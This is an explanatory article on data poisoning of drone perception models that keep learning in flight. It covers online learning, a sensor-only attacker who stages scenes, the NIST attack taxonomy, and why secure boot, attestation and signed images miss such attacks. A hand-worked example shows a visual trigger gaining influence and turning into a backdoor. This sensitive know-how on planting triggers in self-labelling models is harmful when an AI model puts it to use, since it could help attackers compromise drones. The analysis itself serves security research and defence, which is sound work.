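# Data poisoning of drone perception models through their sensors

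## How a drone's perception model works and keeps learning in flight

Data poisoning is the manipulation of the data a machine-learning model learns from to make the model misbehave. In the familiar case, an attacker tampers with a training set before the developer trains the model. Some drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs) are also vulnerable in flight, because their models keep learning from what their sensors record. Anyone who can influence what those sensors record can influence what the model learns, without tampering with the drone or its software.

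Data poisoning threatens a drone's perception model, the neural network that turns camera or other sensor data into judgements such as "obstacle", "landing pad" or "target here". The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets from examples. Engineers train and test a first version, the ground-station model, before take-off. The drone flies with a frozen model if the weights then stay fixed, whereas in online learning it keeps updating them during deployment from data it collects there.

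### From camera frame to motors

*Training on the Fly* (Cereda, Giusti and Palossi, 2024) used a Crazyflie, a commercial drone about 10 cm across. The drone's one task was to stay a fixed distance in front of a walking person and keep that person in the middle of the picture.

The camera produces a greyscale frame of 160 by 96 pixels. The perception model, a convolutional network (which scans images for local patterns) with 304,000 weights, turns the frame into four numbers: the person's position along three axes, measured from the drone, and the direction the person is facing. It can do this 48 times a second. A Kalman filter smooths the four numbers by combining each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. A velocity controller then calculates the speed and direction the drone needs to return to its place. A separate microcontroller handles the low-level flight control that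 keeps the drone in the air and drives the motors.

Only the network comes out of training. Engineers wrote everything after the four numbers as conventional control code.

Larger drones often split the work across two computers. In a typical two-computer system built on PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, a companion computer runs the computer vision and a flight controller runs the flight software, with a fast data link between them. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* describes the flight software for a multi-rotor drone as a cascade of stages. The software first uses the position error, the gap between where the drone is and where it should be, to compute a desired velocity. It uses the velocity error to compute a desired acceleration, which it converts into thrust and tilt. It then uses the tilt error to compute a desired turning rate, and the turning-rate error to compute the commands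 that a last stage divides among the motors. Each stage is a short formula with fixed multipliers, called gains, that an engineer can read and tune. The simplest formula multiplies the error by a gain, and the more elaborate ones add terms for the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change.

These controllers also have built-in limits. PX4 caps the commanded velocity, thrust and tilt, so an extreme command from upstream does not cause an extreme manoeuvre. But the caps only limit how the drone moves, and can't detect whether a person, a wall or a landing pad is really in front of the camera. If the perception model places a person two metres too far to the left, correct control code will fly the drone smoothly, and within its limits, to the wrong place.

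This division is common, but there are exceptions. In an older post about its Skydio 2 drone, the American manufacturer Skydio described a learned network that does the piloting itself, and noted that its learned systems had until then only interpreted the world. Other drones fit the description in *FIRA*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues on investigating drone crashes, well enough: models handle high-level tasks such as obstacle avoidance and target following, and conventional control systems carry out their decisions.

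### Domain shift, and why designers let a model learn after take-off

A perception model is most accurate on scenes like the ones in its training data. Domain shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model processes in use, and it lowers accuracy. A different camera or a new environment can cause it, and a well-known cause is training on simulated images and then using the model on real ones.

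In *On-device Self-supervised Learning of Visual Perception Tasks aboard Hardware-limited Nano-quadrotors*, Cereda, Rusci and colleagues (2024) measured the person-following network's error in a setting it wasn't trained on. They tested two versions, one trained on 75,000 simulated images and one on 2,600 real ones, using 4,700 real images of three people. The version trained on simulated images had a mean error of 0.61, on a scale where a metre of position error counts as much as a radian (about 57 degrees) of heading error. The version trained on real images had a mean error of 0.50. Both did worse than a dummy program that always outputs the average of the test set.

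The researchers then trained the simulator version a little further on 512 frames from the new setting, with exact labels, and its error fell to 0.27. Part of that gain was specific to the person in the frames. The error was 0.38 on a different person in the same surroundings, which was still far better than before the extra training. A couple of minutes of local data can therefore change a model a great deal, and what it learns depends closely on what was in front of the camera.

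Designers can also deal with a change of scene by widening the simulated training set, varying the images artificially, or adding a depth sensor, which is less affected by the change. They can also collect new data at the place of use, label it and retrain the model on the ground. But they often don't know the place of use beforehand, and labelling is slow and can require a motion-capture rig, a room full of cameras that track markers on the person and the drone. Learning aboard the drone avoids these problems, but it also removes the chance for someone to look at the data or test the updated model before the drone relies on it.

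The update itself is one line:

W ← W − η · ∂L/∂W

W stands for the weights. L is the loss, a single number for how wrong the model's outputs are on the current training examples. The term ∂L/∂W is the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step (0.01 on the nano-drone). The arrow means "replace the old weights with these". The minus sign makes the step go downhill, towards a smaller loss. (*Training on the Fly* prints a plus sign there, but lowering the loss takes a minus.)

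L is the most important term for security, because the images and labels that the drone has just collected enter the rule only through it. The rule lowers L whether or not those images and labels are accurate, so if either misrepresents the world, the rule moves the weights towards the misrepresentation.

### A nano-drone that adapts to its surroundings

Nobody supplies exact labels to a drone in the field, so its model usually trains on pseudo-labels, which the model itself or another sensor produces without a human check. Cereda and colleagues derived their training signal mostly from the drone's own motion.

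Suppose the model estimates that the person is 2 metres ahead, and the drone then flies half a metre forward, as measured by its motion sensors. If the person stood still, the model's next estimate should be 1.5 metres. If it is 1.8 instead, the 0.3-metre difference goes into the loss, and the update adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two estimates closer together. The version that worked best compared frames taken two seconds apart.

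This update assumes that the person stood still, because the drone knows roughly how it moved but not how the person did. If the person had in fact stepped back 0.3 metres, the answer of 1.8 metres was correct, and the update makes the model worse. On recordings in which people moved about, training on the consistency signal alone made the model give the same answer for every frame.

The fix was to have the person take up a known position, for instance one metre in front of the drone and facing it, then stand still while the drone moved around and recorded. In the test, 32 of the 512 frames had a known position, and the rest relied on the motion signal. The labels therefore depend on a cooperative person as well as on the drone's own motion, though common summaries of this work mention only the motion. Training on this mixture reduced the error on the test images from 0.61 to 0.43 when all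 the weights could change, and to 0.47 when only the last layer could.

The method fits on such a small machine because it updates only the last layer, which holds 2.5 per cent of the weights. Since the earlier layers never change, the drone can run each frame through them once, keep the 1,920 numbers that come out and discard the image. The 512 frames then take about 1 MB, whereas the full images would fill 7.8 of the 8 MB of memory on the drone's add-on board. Training goes through the 512 examples five times in batches of 32, for a total of 80 weight updates. On a GAP9, a low-power chip, this takes 511 milliseconds and draws 38 milliwatts.

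The half second is the training time on the GAP9. No GAP9 module was available for the Crazyflie, so the drones that flew carried the older GAP8, on which the same training takes 6.6 seconds. The researchers timed the training separately from the flights. Collecting the data takes longer than training on either chip. At four frames a second, the rate in the researchers' recordings, 512 frames take 128 seconds, and the battery lasts at most seven minutes.

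In the flight tests, a person walked a set path in an environment very different from the training data, and the drone had to stay in front of them. The drone flew three times with each model.

| Source of the person's position | Path completed | Mean horizontal position error |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on real images, no adaptation | 0% | 2.68 m (runs ended early) |
| Model trained in simulation, no adaptation | 91% | 1.05 m (one run ended early) |
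| Simulation model, last layer adapted with onboard labels | 100% | 0.78 m |
| Simulation model, all weights adapted with onboard labels | 92% | 1.03 m (one run ended early) |
| Simulation model, all weights adapted with exact labels | 100% | 0.70 m |
| Motion-capture system, no model | 100% | 0.18 m |

The paper's main results are a position error up to 26 per cent lower and a mission that only the adapted drone could complete. Both are in the table, but they compare the adapted model with different baselines. The 26 per cent is the fall from 1.05 to 0.78 metres relative to the simulation model before adaptation, which already completed 91 per cent of the path. The model that failed outright was trained on real images and flew away from the person at once, and none of the adapted models was built from it. The second and third rows of the table therefore give the like-for-like comparison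 for learning on the drone. They show a real but modest improvement, based on three flights each with one person in one place. Letting all the weights change on the same onboard labels gained almost nothing in flight.

In their other paper, Cereda and colleagues describe this learning as the first part of the mission, after which the drone flies on the adapted weights. Huang and colleagues instead consider models that update continuously until the drone lands or crashes. Test-time adaptation, a related family of methods, makes small updates from unlabelled inputs, usually after each batch, and often changes only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values. The more often a drone updates its model, the more of the mission it spends exposed to bad data.

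### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

A delivery drone might learn to recognise landing pads with the help of its laser altimeter. When the altimeter detects a flat surface below, the drone stores the camera image of that surface with the pseudo-label "landing pad". The pseudo-label is wrong if the surface is, for example, the roof of a van.

An attacker could paint a pattern on a roof that the model mistakes for a landing pad, causing the drone to descend towards it. If the model's weights stay the same, this is evasion, and painting over the pattern fixes the problem. Poisoning changes the weights. For example, an attacker could stage scenes that the drone records and learns from, so that an hour later it fails to recognise a genuine landing pad in another street where nothing has been staged.

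A backdoor is a narrower result of poisoning, in which the model learns a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a visible pattern or object that the attacker wants the model to associate with a chosen output. In the delivery case, the drone might land normally unless a particular sign stands beside the pad, in which case it classifies the pad as an obstacle. Huang and colleagues give a simulated military example in which the attacker benefits from removing the trigger instead. A drone follows enemy tanks and keeps training on what it films. The enemy puts a mark on its tanks, and over the mission the model comes to rely on the mark to follow them. When the enemy removes the mark, the drone loses its target and hovers in place, where it is easy to capture or shoot down.

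After an evasion attack, the weights on the drone still match the ground-station model, so engineers who have the camera frame can reproduce the error by replaying it on the ground. Replaying the frame may not reproduce an error caused by poisoning, because the faulty weights existed only on the drone.

On a drone that learns in flight, one object can cause both evasion and poisoning. When a pattern fools the model in a single frame, the drone may store it in memory with the false pseudo-label and then train on it. Harmful updates can also happen by accident, as when the person who stepped back at the wrong moment corrupted the nano-drone's training signal. The word "poisoning" applies only when someone does this on purpose.

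### Who actually flies with a model that learns

*FIRA* opens by stating that drones "often" use online learning. As evidence that modern drones use it, the paper cites sources including Skydio's page on autonomy and the home page of the delivery firm Wing. Skydio's page does not support the claim. It advertises AI "trained on nearly a decade of flying hours", which describes training before release. It also says that the X10 drone constantly maps its environment as it flies, which may be the source of the confusion. Mapping updates the data the drone stores about its surroundings, but does not change the weights of the network that interprets the camera images.

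Firmer evidence from 2025 and 2026 is hard to find, and what exists suggests that models are trained on the ground. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported on Avengers AI Labs, where developers train AI for battlefield drones on a central store of more than five million annotated frames. British companies will work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the data. This training takes place on a central platform rather than aboard a drone in flight, although the report does not rule out further learning after release.

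The gap between field and laboratory is narrowing, though. Improving a deployed model usually means extracting the operational data, sending it to analysts and waiting weeks for an update, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *DIU contract advances rapid edge AI retraining for counter drone systems* (2026). The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has hired two firms to demonstrate retraining within hours on the device itself, after operators flag mistakes. The contract covers systems that detect hostile drones, but it still shows a customer paying to move training out of the data centre and into the field.

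Research drones have been learning in flight for some time, with the most convincing results in flight control. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a real quadrotor adapted its hovering to wind within two or three updates. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), a drone raised its top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. Both systems adjust how the drone flies by learning from how it moves, so staging a scene in front of the camera is not an obvious way to corrupt that learning.

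There is less work on perception. *AdaptFly* (2025) adapts the labelling of image regions to new conditions such as rain, aboard a drone, in one to two seconds per image. It optimises a visual prompt, an extra input that accompanies the image, without retraining the network, so it is not online learning in the strict sense. Recent camera images still shape its later outputs, which is the weakness that matters here, and its drones also share their prompts through a common pool. For object detection, the task behind most "obstacle" and "target here" judgements, the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls test-time adaptation "barely explored". *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from September, still lists rapid online adaptation of drones to changing flight conditions as an open challenge.

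Certification seems a more likely obstacle for manufacturers than computing power, at least for civil aircraft. The half-second training run fits on a chip meant for nano-drones, which have roughly a thousandth of the memory and processing power of larger drones. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published in 2024, separates "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. A manufacturer can test each version of a learned system before release. A learning system has no fixed version to test, so the manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA does not forbid learning systems, but it classes them as ongoing research topics and says they may need new regulations. It also names small uncrewed aircraft as a good place to gain early experience with AI.

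No public source from 2025 or 2026 identifies a drone on sale that changes the weights of its perception model in flight, though military programmes might do so without announcing it. As far as is publicly known, in-flight learning of perception is a research technique with a working demonstration on a palm-sized drone, so it is too strong to say that drones often learn this way.

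## What the attacker controls and why protecting the device does not stop it

A sensor-only attacker can change what a drone's sensors record but cannot access the drone, its software, its communication links or its model weights. Huang and colleagues designed their crash-investigation method for these attacks, in which the attacker manipulates the surroundings so that cameras, satellite-navigation receivers and other sensors collect data the attacker chooses. They assume that the radio channel is secure and free of jamming, that no malicious code runs on the drone, and that the ground station has no malware that would interfere with an investigation.

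These assumptions narrow the research problem and don't describe the average drone. An attacker who finds an unprotected radio link will probably use that instead of the sensors. The sensor-only case applies to drones whose operators have already secured the easier routes.

The attacker can:

- place, mark, move or remove objects where the drone will record them
- choose the timing, so that a pattern is present while the drone learns and absent later, or the reverse
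- send false signals to a sensor, such as imitation satellite-navigation signals (GPS spoofing)
- watch from outside how the drone reacts

The attacker cannot:

- open the drone or plug anything into it
- install software, change logs or reprogram the controller
- send commands, or alter and block messages to and from the ground station
- read or write the weights, the stored training examples or their labels

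The attacker must know, or guess:

- roughly where and when the drone will fly, and what its camera will see from there
- whether the model learns in flight, and during which part of the mission
- where the training labels come from
- enough about the model to predict what it will learn from a given scene

Huang and colleagues do not specify what the attacker knows, so the last list is inferred from how such drones learn. A wrong guess about how a drone learns can ruin the attack. The person-following nano-drone learns only at the start of its mission, so a scene staged after that can mislead it but cannot poison it. Its labels come mostly from its own motion, so an attacker who expected them to come from a laser altimeter would stage the wrong scene.

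The threat model includes GPS spoofing and the injection of false signals into sensors, but the attacks that Huang and colleagues implemented in simulation all used visual triggers.

### The attack in the NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks on AI systems by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For models that classify or predict, it lists six capabilities, and an attacker who can act only through the sensors has some of them only in part.

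| Capability | What a sensor-only attacker has |
|---|---|
| Training data control: inserting or modifying training examples | Yes, for scenes that the drone records and learns from |
| Testing data control: altering the inputs of a deployed model | Yes, through the same sensors |
| Control over labels (NIST lists its absence, as "label limit") | Indirect: the drone assigns the label, but the scene can influence it |
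| Model control: changing the weights | No direct access |
| Source code control: changing the learning software | No |
| Query access: submitting inputs and reading the outputs | Only by staging a scene and watching how the drone moves |

According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. If the model is trained in a data centre, the attacker has to get poisoned examples into the training set and later present the trigger wherever the model is in use. A drone that learns in flight takes in both the poisoned examples and the trigger through the same camera.

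The taxonomy gives each class of attack a code. If poisoning makes the delivery drone bad at recognising landing pads everywhere, the attack is availability poisoning (NISTAML.013). If the drone fails only at one pad the attacker chose, the attack is targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024). If it fails at any pad with a certain sign beside it, the attack is a backdoor (NISTAML.021 and 023). Using a pattern on a roof to fool a frozen model is evasion (NISTAML.022).

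The term "clean-label poisoning" (NISTAML.012) is harder to apply. NIST uses it for attacks in which the attacker supplies the examples and someone else labels them, as when an attacker submits files to a malware database and antivirus software assigns the labels. A sensor-only attacker always meets this definition, because the drone does its own labelling. But the drone's labelling rule can have flaws that an attacker can exploit. If the drone stores a van roof as "landing pad" because the roof is flat, the label is false even though the attacker did not assign it. The term fits best when the labels are correct as well as outside the attacker's control.

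NIST's division into stages fits less well, because it places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, and a drone that learns in flight is in both at once. The closest precedent in the taxonomy involves detectors that look for cyberattacks on an industrial plant's control system. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the plant's normal operation because the readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later treats a real attack as normal.

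Road vehicles have the same overlap between input and training data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists three places where an attacker can strike a vehicle's vision system: the data, the model and the input. When the model is frozen, the developer holds the training data and the input comes from the road, so different people can guard each. When the model learns online, the input becomes training data within minutes, and nobody checks it first.

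### How much the attacker knows about the model

NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. An attack is black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's behaviour, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between.

Online learning makes white-box knowledge hard to keep. If an attacker steals the ground-station model, the copy matches the drone's model only until the first update. After that, the attacker could work out the new weights only by knowing everything else the drone had recorded and learned from, so the attack is grey-box for most of the flight. White-box experiments are still useful because they test the worst case, but they assume more knowledge than a sensor-only attacker is likely to have.

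Black-box attacks are difficult for a different reason: the attacker has to query the model many times. NIST reports that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is a small number for an online service that answers in milliseconds. To query a drone's model, the attacker has to set up a scene, wait for the drone to pass and infer the model's output from how the drone flies. Doing this several hundred times would be slow and conspicuous.

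A more practical option is to train a substitute model, develop the attack on it and rely on the attack transferring to the real model. NIST describes this as the most popular grey-box method for availability poisoning. Drone developers make this easier by reusing public designs. Huang and colleagues, for example, built their learning models on MobileNetV2, a standard compact network that anyone can download.

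### What each device protection checks

An attacker could set up a flat platform on a roof under the delivery drone's route, and the drone could store an image of it as a "landing pad" and train on that image. This can happen even while all of the device's usual protections are working.

**Tamper-resistant casing** protects against someone who has physical access to the drone. Depending on the design, it makes the electronics hard to reach, shows visible signs of tampering, or erases secret keys when someone breaks in. The platform on the roof doesn't need to break in, because its image enters through the lens, which has to let in outside light for the drone to work.

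**Encrypted storage** stops someone who removes the memory from reading it, and some forms also detect changes to the stored data. Drones need this more than most devices. Rout and Kumar (2025) note in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* that drones commonly keep flight logs, waypoints and telemetry in onboard memory or on micro SD cards. But encryption does not stop the poisoning, because the drone's own software writes the image of the platform to storage, encrypts it and its false label like any other record, and decrypts both unaltered when training begins.

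**Secure boot** checks the software before it starts. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and the drone uses the matching public key to confirm that the firmware came from the manufacturer and has not been changed. PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot* describes a version in which the bootloader, a small program that runs first, makes this check at every reset. If the firmware is unsigned, altered or signed with the wrong key, the flight software does not start. PX4 intends the feature for manufacturers, who must replace the test key used in its example build. That key is published in the source code, so anyone could sign firmware that a drone still using it would accept. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* describes a similar scheme for another widely used open-source autopilot, with an extra key that lets a senior ArduPilot developer rescue a partner's locked drone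 in an emergency.

The platform passes this check for two reasons. First, PX4's signature covers the flight controller's firmware, but on a two-computer drone the perception model runs on the companion computer. Second, a manufacturer can add secure boot to the companion computer, but that check runs at start-up and the model learns afterwards. The manufacturer cannot put the learned weights inside the signed image either, because the first update would invalidate the signature and the drone would not start the next time.

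Restarting the drone may undo the damage. If the drone keeps its learned weights only in working memory, a restart discards them and reloads the ground-station model, which removes the poisoning along with everything useful the drone had learned. If the drone saves the weights for the next flight, the poisoning remains.

**Authenticated command links** check who sent a message. PX4 and ArduPilot use a message format called MAVLink to communicate with their ground stations. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies that a signed message carries 13 extra bytes, including a link number and a timestamp that must increase with every message, so an attacker cannot simply record an old command and send it again. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, signing is off by default and does not encrypt anything. Even with signing on, PX4 accepts unsigned radio-status, air-traffic and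 collision-warning messages, since these can come from equipment that does not support signing.

An attacker who builds a platform sends no message, so the link has nothing to reject. The signature can even add false reassurance, because when the poisoned model reports a landing pad that isn't there, the ground station receives the false report with a valid signature.

**Remote attestation** lets a remote verifier check what software a device is running. *DB-PAISA* (2024), a paper on household and industrial devices, describes the usual exchange. The verifier sends the device a random challenge. The device computes an unforgeable check value from its software and the challenge, then sends it back. The verifier compares it with the value for the expected software. Because the challenge is new each time, a device that has since been compromised can't reuse an old answer.

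*Privaros* (2020) applies attestation to delivery drones so that a building or campus could check a visiting drone before letting it in. An isolated part of the drone's processor records a chain of hashes of the programs that load during start-up. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that, in practice, changes whenever the data does. The drone's attestation report also lists the applications that have started since. This kind of attestation can expose certain kinds of hidden malicious software. Researchers are still working on versions light enough for whole fleets, which *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists as future work.

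The attestation report for the drone over the platform is accurate. The right programs loaded in the right order, including the learning program, which the operator installed. Only the weights are wrong, and they are in the working memory of a running program. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025), a paper on networks of trustworthy sensors, notes that none of the deployed approaches it considers inspects working memory while programs run.

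### Attesting weights that change by design

Including the weights in the attestation works well for a frozen model, because the operator can hash the released weights once and flag any drone that reports a different hash. In online learning, every update produces a new hash. The verifier has no reference hash to compare it with, so it cannot tell a healthy update from a poisoned one.

Verifying the learning process avoids the need for a fixed hash. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, developed a system called SLAPP for small devices that collect sensor data and train on it. They had federated learning in mind, in which many devices train on their own data and send the resulting weights to a server that combines them. SLAPP relies on a processor with an isolated section, the Secure World, that ordinary software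 cannot alter. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The verifier signs a request that names the function to run, its inputs and a counter that rises with each request.
2. The Secure World checks the request, switches off interrupts so that no other program can cut in, and hashes the program memory together with the request.
3. The function starts in the ordinary part of the processor. Before it uses any stored data, the Secure World compares a hash of that data with the one it saved after the last approved run.
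4. When the function has changed the stored data, the Secure World saves the new hash.
5. The Secure World signs the hash from step 2 together with the function's output, and the verifier checks the signature against the code it expects.

The verifier can check the stored data without having its expected value. A valid signature means the data comes from an unbroken chain of approved steps and nobody altered it between steps. On a drone, the stored data would be the weights and the training examples. The training function in the paper is the same gradient descent step that the nano-drone uses.

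Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built SLAPP on a microcontroller development board, and moving it to a drone would take some work. SLAPP's basic form keeps interrupts off while the function runs, and training takes between half a second and 6.6 seconds on the nano-drone's chips. A processor that also stabilises the drone could not leave interrupts off for that long. Training on a separate chip would avoid the conflict, and the researchers also describe how to relax the restriction on interrupts.

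Even if SLAPP worked perfectly, it would not detect the platform on the roof. The approved function reads the real camera and altimeter, stores what they recorded, and trains on it with the approved code. Every hash matches, so the verifier receives a valid proof for a poisoned model. The paper's title includes "poisoning prevention", and SLAPP does prevent poisoning by the attacker in its threat model, who takes over the device's software and forges the data or the weights it reports. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes describe the device as the source of poisoned data, but for a sensor-only attacker the source is outside the device, in front of the lens.

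The same applies to systems for larger computers. *ExclaveFL* (2024) produces a signed record of each step in a federated training job, which links hashes of the input data, the code and the result. It slows training by less than 12 per cent. *Training Witnesses* (2026) attests individual training steps and streams the proofs to the verifier because they are too large to store conveniently on the training machine. Streaming them from a drone could be difficult, since Huang and colleagues put typical drone links at only 0.25 to 5 megabits per second.

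After an accident, such records could still establish which examples went into which update. Someone would need to have kept the images, though, because nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash.

A ground station could also repeat the training and compare the results. The nano-drone stores its 512 training examples in about 1 MB, which would take between 2 and 32 seconds to send at those link speeds. If the calculation is exactly repeatable, the ground station would get the same weights as the drone even if an attacker had altered the scene, because both would train on the same false examples. The operator would still gain a copy of the current model to test.

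### Signed images of a staged scene

A camera could sign each image it takes. The signature would show which camera took the image and that nobody had changed it since, and a timestamp could show when it was taken. This would stop an attacker who swaps images in storage or feeds false ones down the cable between camera and computer, but not a sensor-only attacker, who does neither.

Research on trusted sensors shows what such a guarantee covers. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) addresses how the recipient of a sensor reading can know that the expected software on the expected device produced it. *Cerisier* (2026) addresses a similar question with formal proof. In one of its examples, an isolated program with sole access to a sensor reads a value, and a second isolated program doubles it. A remote verifier can then be certain that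 the number it receives is a processed reading from that sensor. The example represents the sensor by a memory location containing the number 21, so the verifier receives 42. The proof covers everything that happens to the 21 after it appears in that location, but not whether 21 was a true measurement.

For a camera, the corresponding gap lies between the scene and the light-sensitive chip. The picture shows the platform accurately and has a valid signature, but the drone then gives it the false label "landing pad". False signals that reach the sensor's circuitry before the signing step would also get a valid signature.

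Navigation satellites can sign their broadcasts, which can help against some forms of GPS spoofing because a receiver can reject an imitation that lacks the signature. Light reflected from a roof has no transmitter that could sign it, so a staged visual scene has to be caught by other means, such as a second sensor that measures something the attacker did not fake.

### Getting near the drone, and getting hold of one

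The attack gets around the drone's physical security, but the attacker still has to put something where the drone will see it, and usually has to do so well enough and often enough to affect the training.

In simulations by Huang and colleagues, the model updated itself after every 32 frames. At the nano-drone's recording rate of four frames a second, a batch that size takes eight seconds to fill. A drone that passes a rooftop object and has it in view for two seconds records eight frames of it, a quarter of one batch. By this rough estimate, the attacker may need many such passes or objects. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than ordinary ones, which raises the number further.

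How hard this is depends mostly on the mission. After an attacker visits a platform once, a delivery drone that flies to the same pads every day will pass it repeatedly. A search drone sent to an unpredictable place gives an attacker little time to prepare. Military target following may be the easiest case, because the drone comes to the attacker. In the tank example, the enemy already owns the objects that the drone is there to film.

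Ordinary security around the flight path therefore matters, because fences and patrols near landing sites, unpublished routes and changes of route all make staging harder. A staged object is also evidence that someone can find and photograph, a risk that an attacker working from another country through software doesn't face.

The attacker must be nearby, which also limits the scale of the attack. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes warn that one software flaw can expose every device of the same type, because operators deploy identical devices in large numbers. A platform on a roof, however, reaches only the drones that fly over it. That limit disappears if the drones share what they learn through federated learning or a common pool like AdaptFly's.

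Protecting the device also makes the staged attack harder because it hides useful information from the attacker. An attacker who captures a drone with readable storage can learn the model's weights, the learning program and the rule that produces the labels, which are most of what the attacker would otherwise have to guess. NIST makes the general point that access to such information can be crucial for stronger attacks, even when the attacker cannot change it. Drones from one fleet are likely to carry the same ground-station model, so capturing one could expose the starting weights of all of them.

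The protections that help here are encryption and tamper-resistant key storage. Secure boot and signed messages do not help, because a signature leaves the content readable. Key storage is a weakness in practice. PX4 keeps the secret key for its command link in a file on the SD card, where anyone holding the card can read it. If a drone stored the key to its encrypted weights the same way, the encryption would protect very little after the drone was captured.

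If poisoning leads to a drone's capture, as in the tank example, the enemy could get its perception model and use it to plan the next attack, unless the drone's storage and casing keep the model secret.

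## How staged scenes corrupt a model's training data

None of the protections on the drone stops it from training on a scene that someone has arranged for it. The damage happens in ordinary steps, and each component can do its job correctly throughout. The tank-following drone, which Huang and colleagues use as their motivating example, shows the sequence:

1. The enemy puts the same mark on all of its tanks.
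2. The drone's camera records the marked tanks as the drone follows them.
3. The perception model classifies each new frame as "target here", and the drone stores that answer as the frame's label. The label is correct, because the frame does show an enemy tank.
4. Once enough frames have built up, training adjusts the weights so that similar frames get the answer "target here" more strongly. Some of the weights it adjusts respond to the mark.
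5. From then on, the model's answer depends partly on the mark, and the enemy controls where the mark appears.

The harm occurs in the fourth step. A label applies to the whole frame and does not indicate which part of the picture makes it true. If the tank and the mark always appear together, the training data is consistent with a model that detects tanks, a model that detects marks, and any mixture of the two. The update rule lowers the loss and does not favor the model an engineer would want.

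### A classifier small enough to work out by hand

A classifier with two weights is enough to show how a mark gains influence. Its inputs are two features, each equal to 1 if present in the frame and 0 if absent: the target's shape and the trigger. Its output p is the probability that the frame shows a target:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁ · shape + w₂ · trigger + b

At the start, the weight on the shape (w₁) is 2, the weight on the trigger (w₂) is 0, and the bias b, which sets the score for an empty frame, is −1. The trigger therefore has no effect on the score. The classifier gives 0.73 for a frame with the target's shape and 0.27 for a frame without it, and it classifies any frame scoring above 0.5 as a target.

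For a classifier of this kind (with the usual logarithmic loss), the update rule becomes very simple. The bias, and the weight of each feature present in the frame, change by

η · (label − p)

Here the label is 1 for "target" and 0 for "not target", and the learning rate η is 1. The weight of an absent feature does not change.

Suppose the classifier now receives three frames that contain both the shape and the trigger. It gives the first a probability of 0.73, labels it "target", and raises both weights and the bias by the remaining error, 0.27. It gives the second frame 0.86 and raises them by 0.14, then gives the third 0.90 and raises them by 0.10. These updates raise the trigger's weight from 0 to 0.51.

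A second run gives a comparison. It starts from the same original classifier and uses three frames that contain the shape without the trigger.

| Frame to classify | Before learning | After three frames with shape and trigger | After three frames with shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Shape alone | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Shape and trigger | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
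| Neither | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Even after the clean run, the score for the trigger alone rises to 0.40, because training only on targets raises the bias and makes the classifier more likely to label any frame "target". The score reaches 0.50 only when the classifier also learns a weight for the trigger itself.

All the labels so far have been correct, but the poisoned classifier now gives the trigger alone a score of 0.5035 before rounding, just over the threshold. If the next frame contains only the trigger, the classifier labels it "target" and trains on that false label, which raises its score for the next such frame to 0.73. The classifier from the clean run labels the same frame "not target", and its score falls to 0.23. A few correctly labelled frames can therefore cause a self-labelling model to produce false labels and then reinforce them.

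The trigger also gains less when the classifier is already confident. If the shape's weight had started at 6 instead of 2, the three staged frames would have raised the score for the trigger alone only from 0.27 to 0.28, because the classifier would have had almost no error to correct. Domain shift, which is a reason to use online learning, makes a model less certain and so lets a trigger gain more.

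Training a real network divides the credit for a label among the features present in much the same way, although the network has no single weight for "trigger" and the update is an average over a batch of frames.

### Where the labels come from

Each source of labels relies on an assumption about the scene, and an attacker who controls the scene may be able to break it.

| Source of the label | Assumption | How a staged scene can break it |
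|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | The model is already right about most frames, for the right reasons | An object beside a correctly recognised target gains weight, and the resulting mistakes become labels |
| A second sensor | Both sensors measure the same thing | The camera sees an object outside the other sensor's path |
| The drone's own motion | The person it follows is standing still | The person moves |
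| A person in an agreed position | The person cooperates | The person stands somewhere else |
| A human labeller | The labelled object is the only clue to the label | The scene contains a second clue that always agrees with the label |

Researchers have studied self-labelling most closely in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) treats pseudo-labels, the model's own guesses, as the training labels of the poisoned examples, so anything that influences those guesses also influences what the model learns. The attack in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) needs control of only 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data, whereas clean-label attacks with the same goal on ordinary supervised learning need 1 per cent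 of the labelled data.

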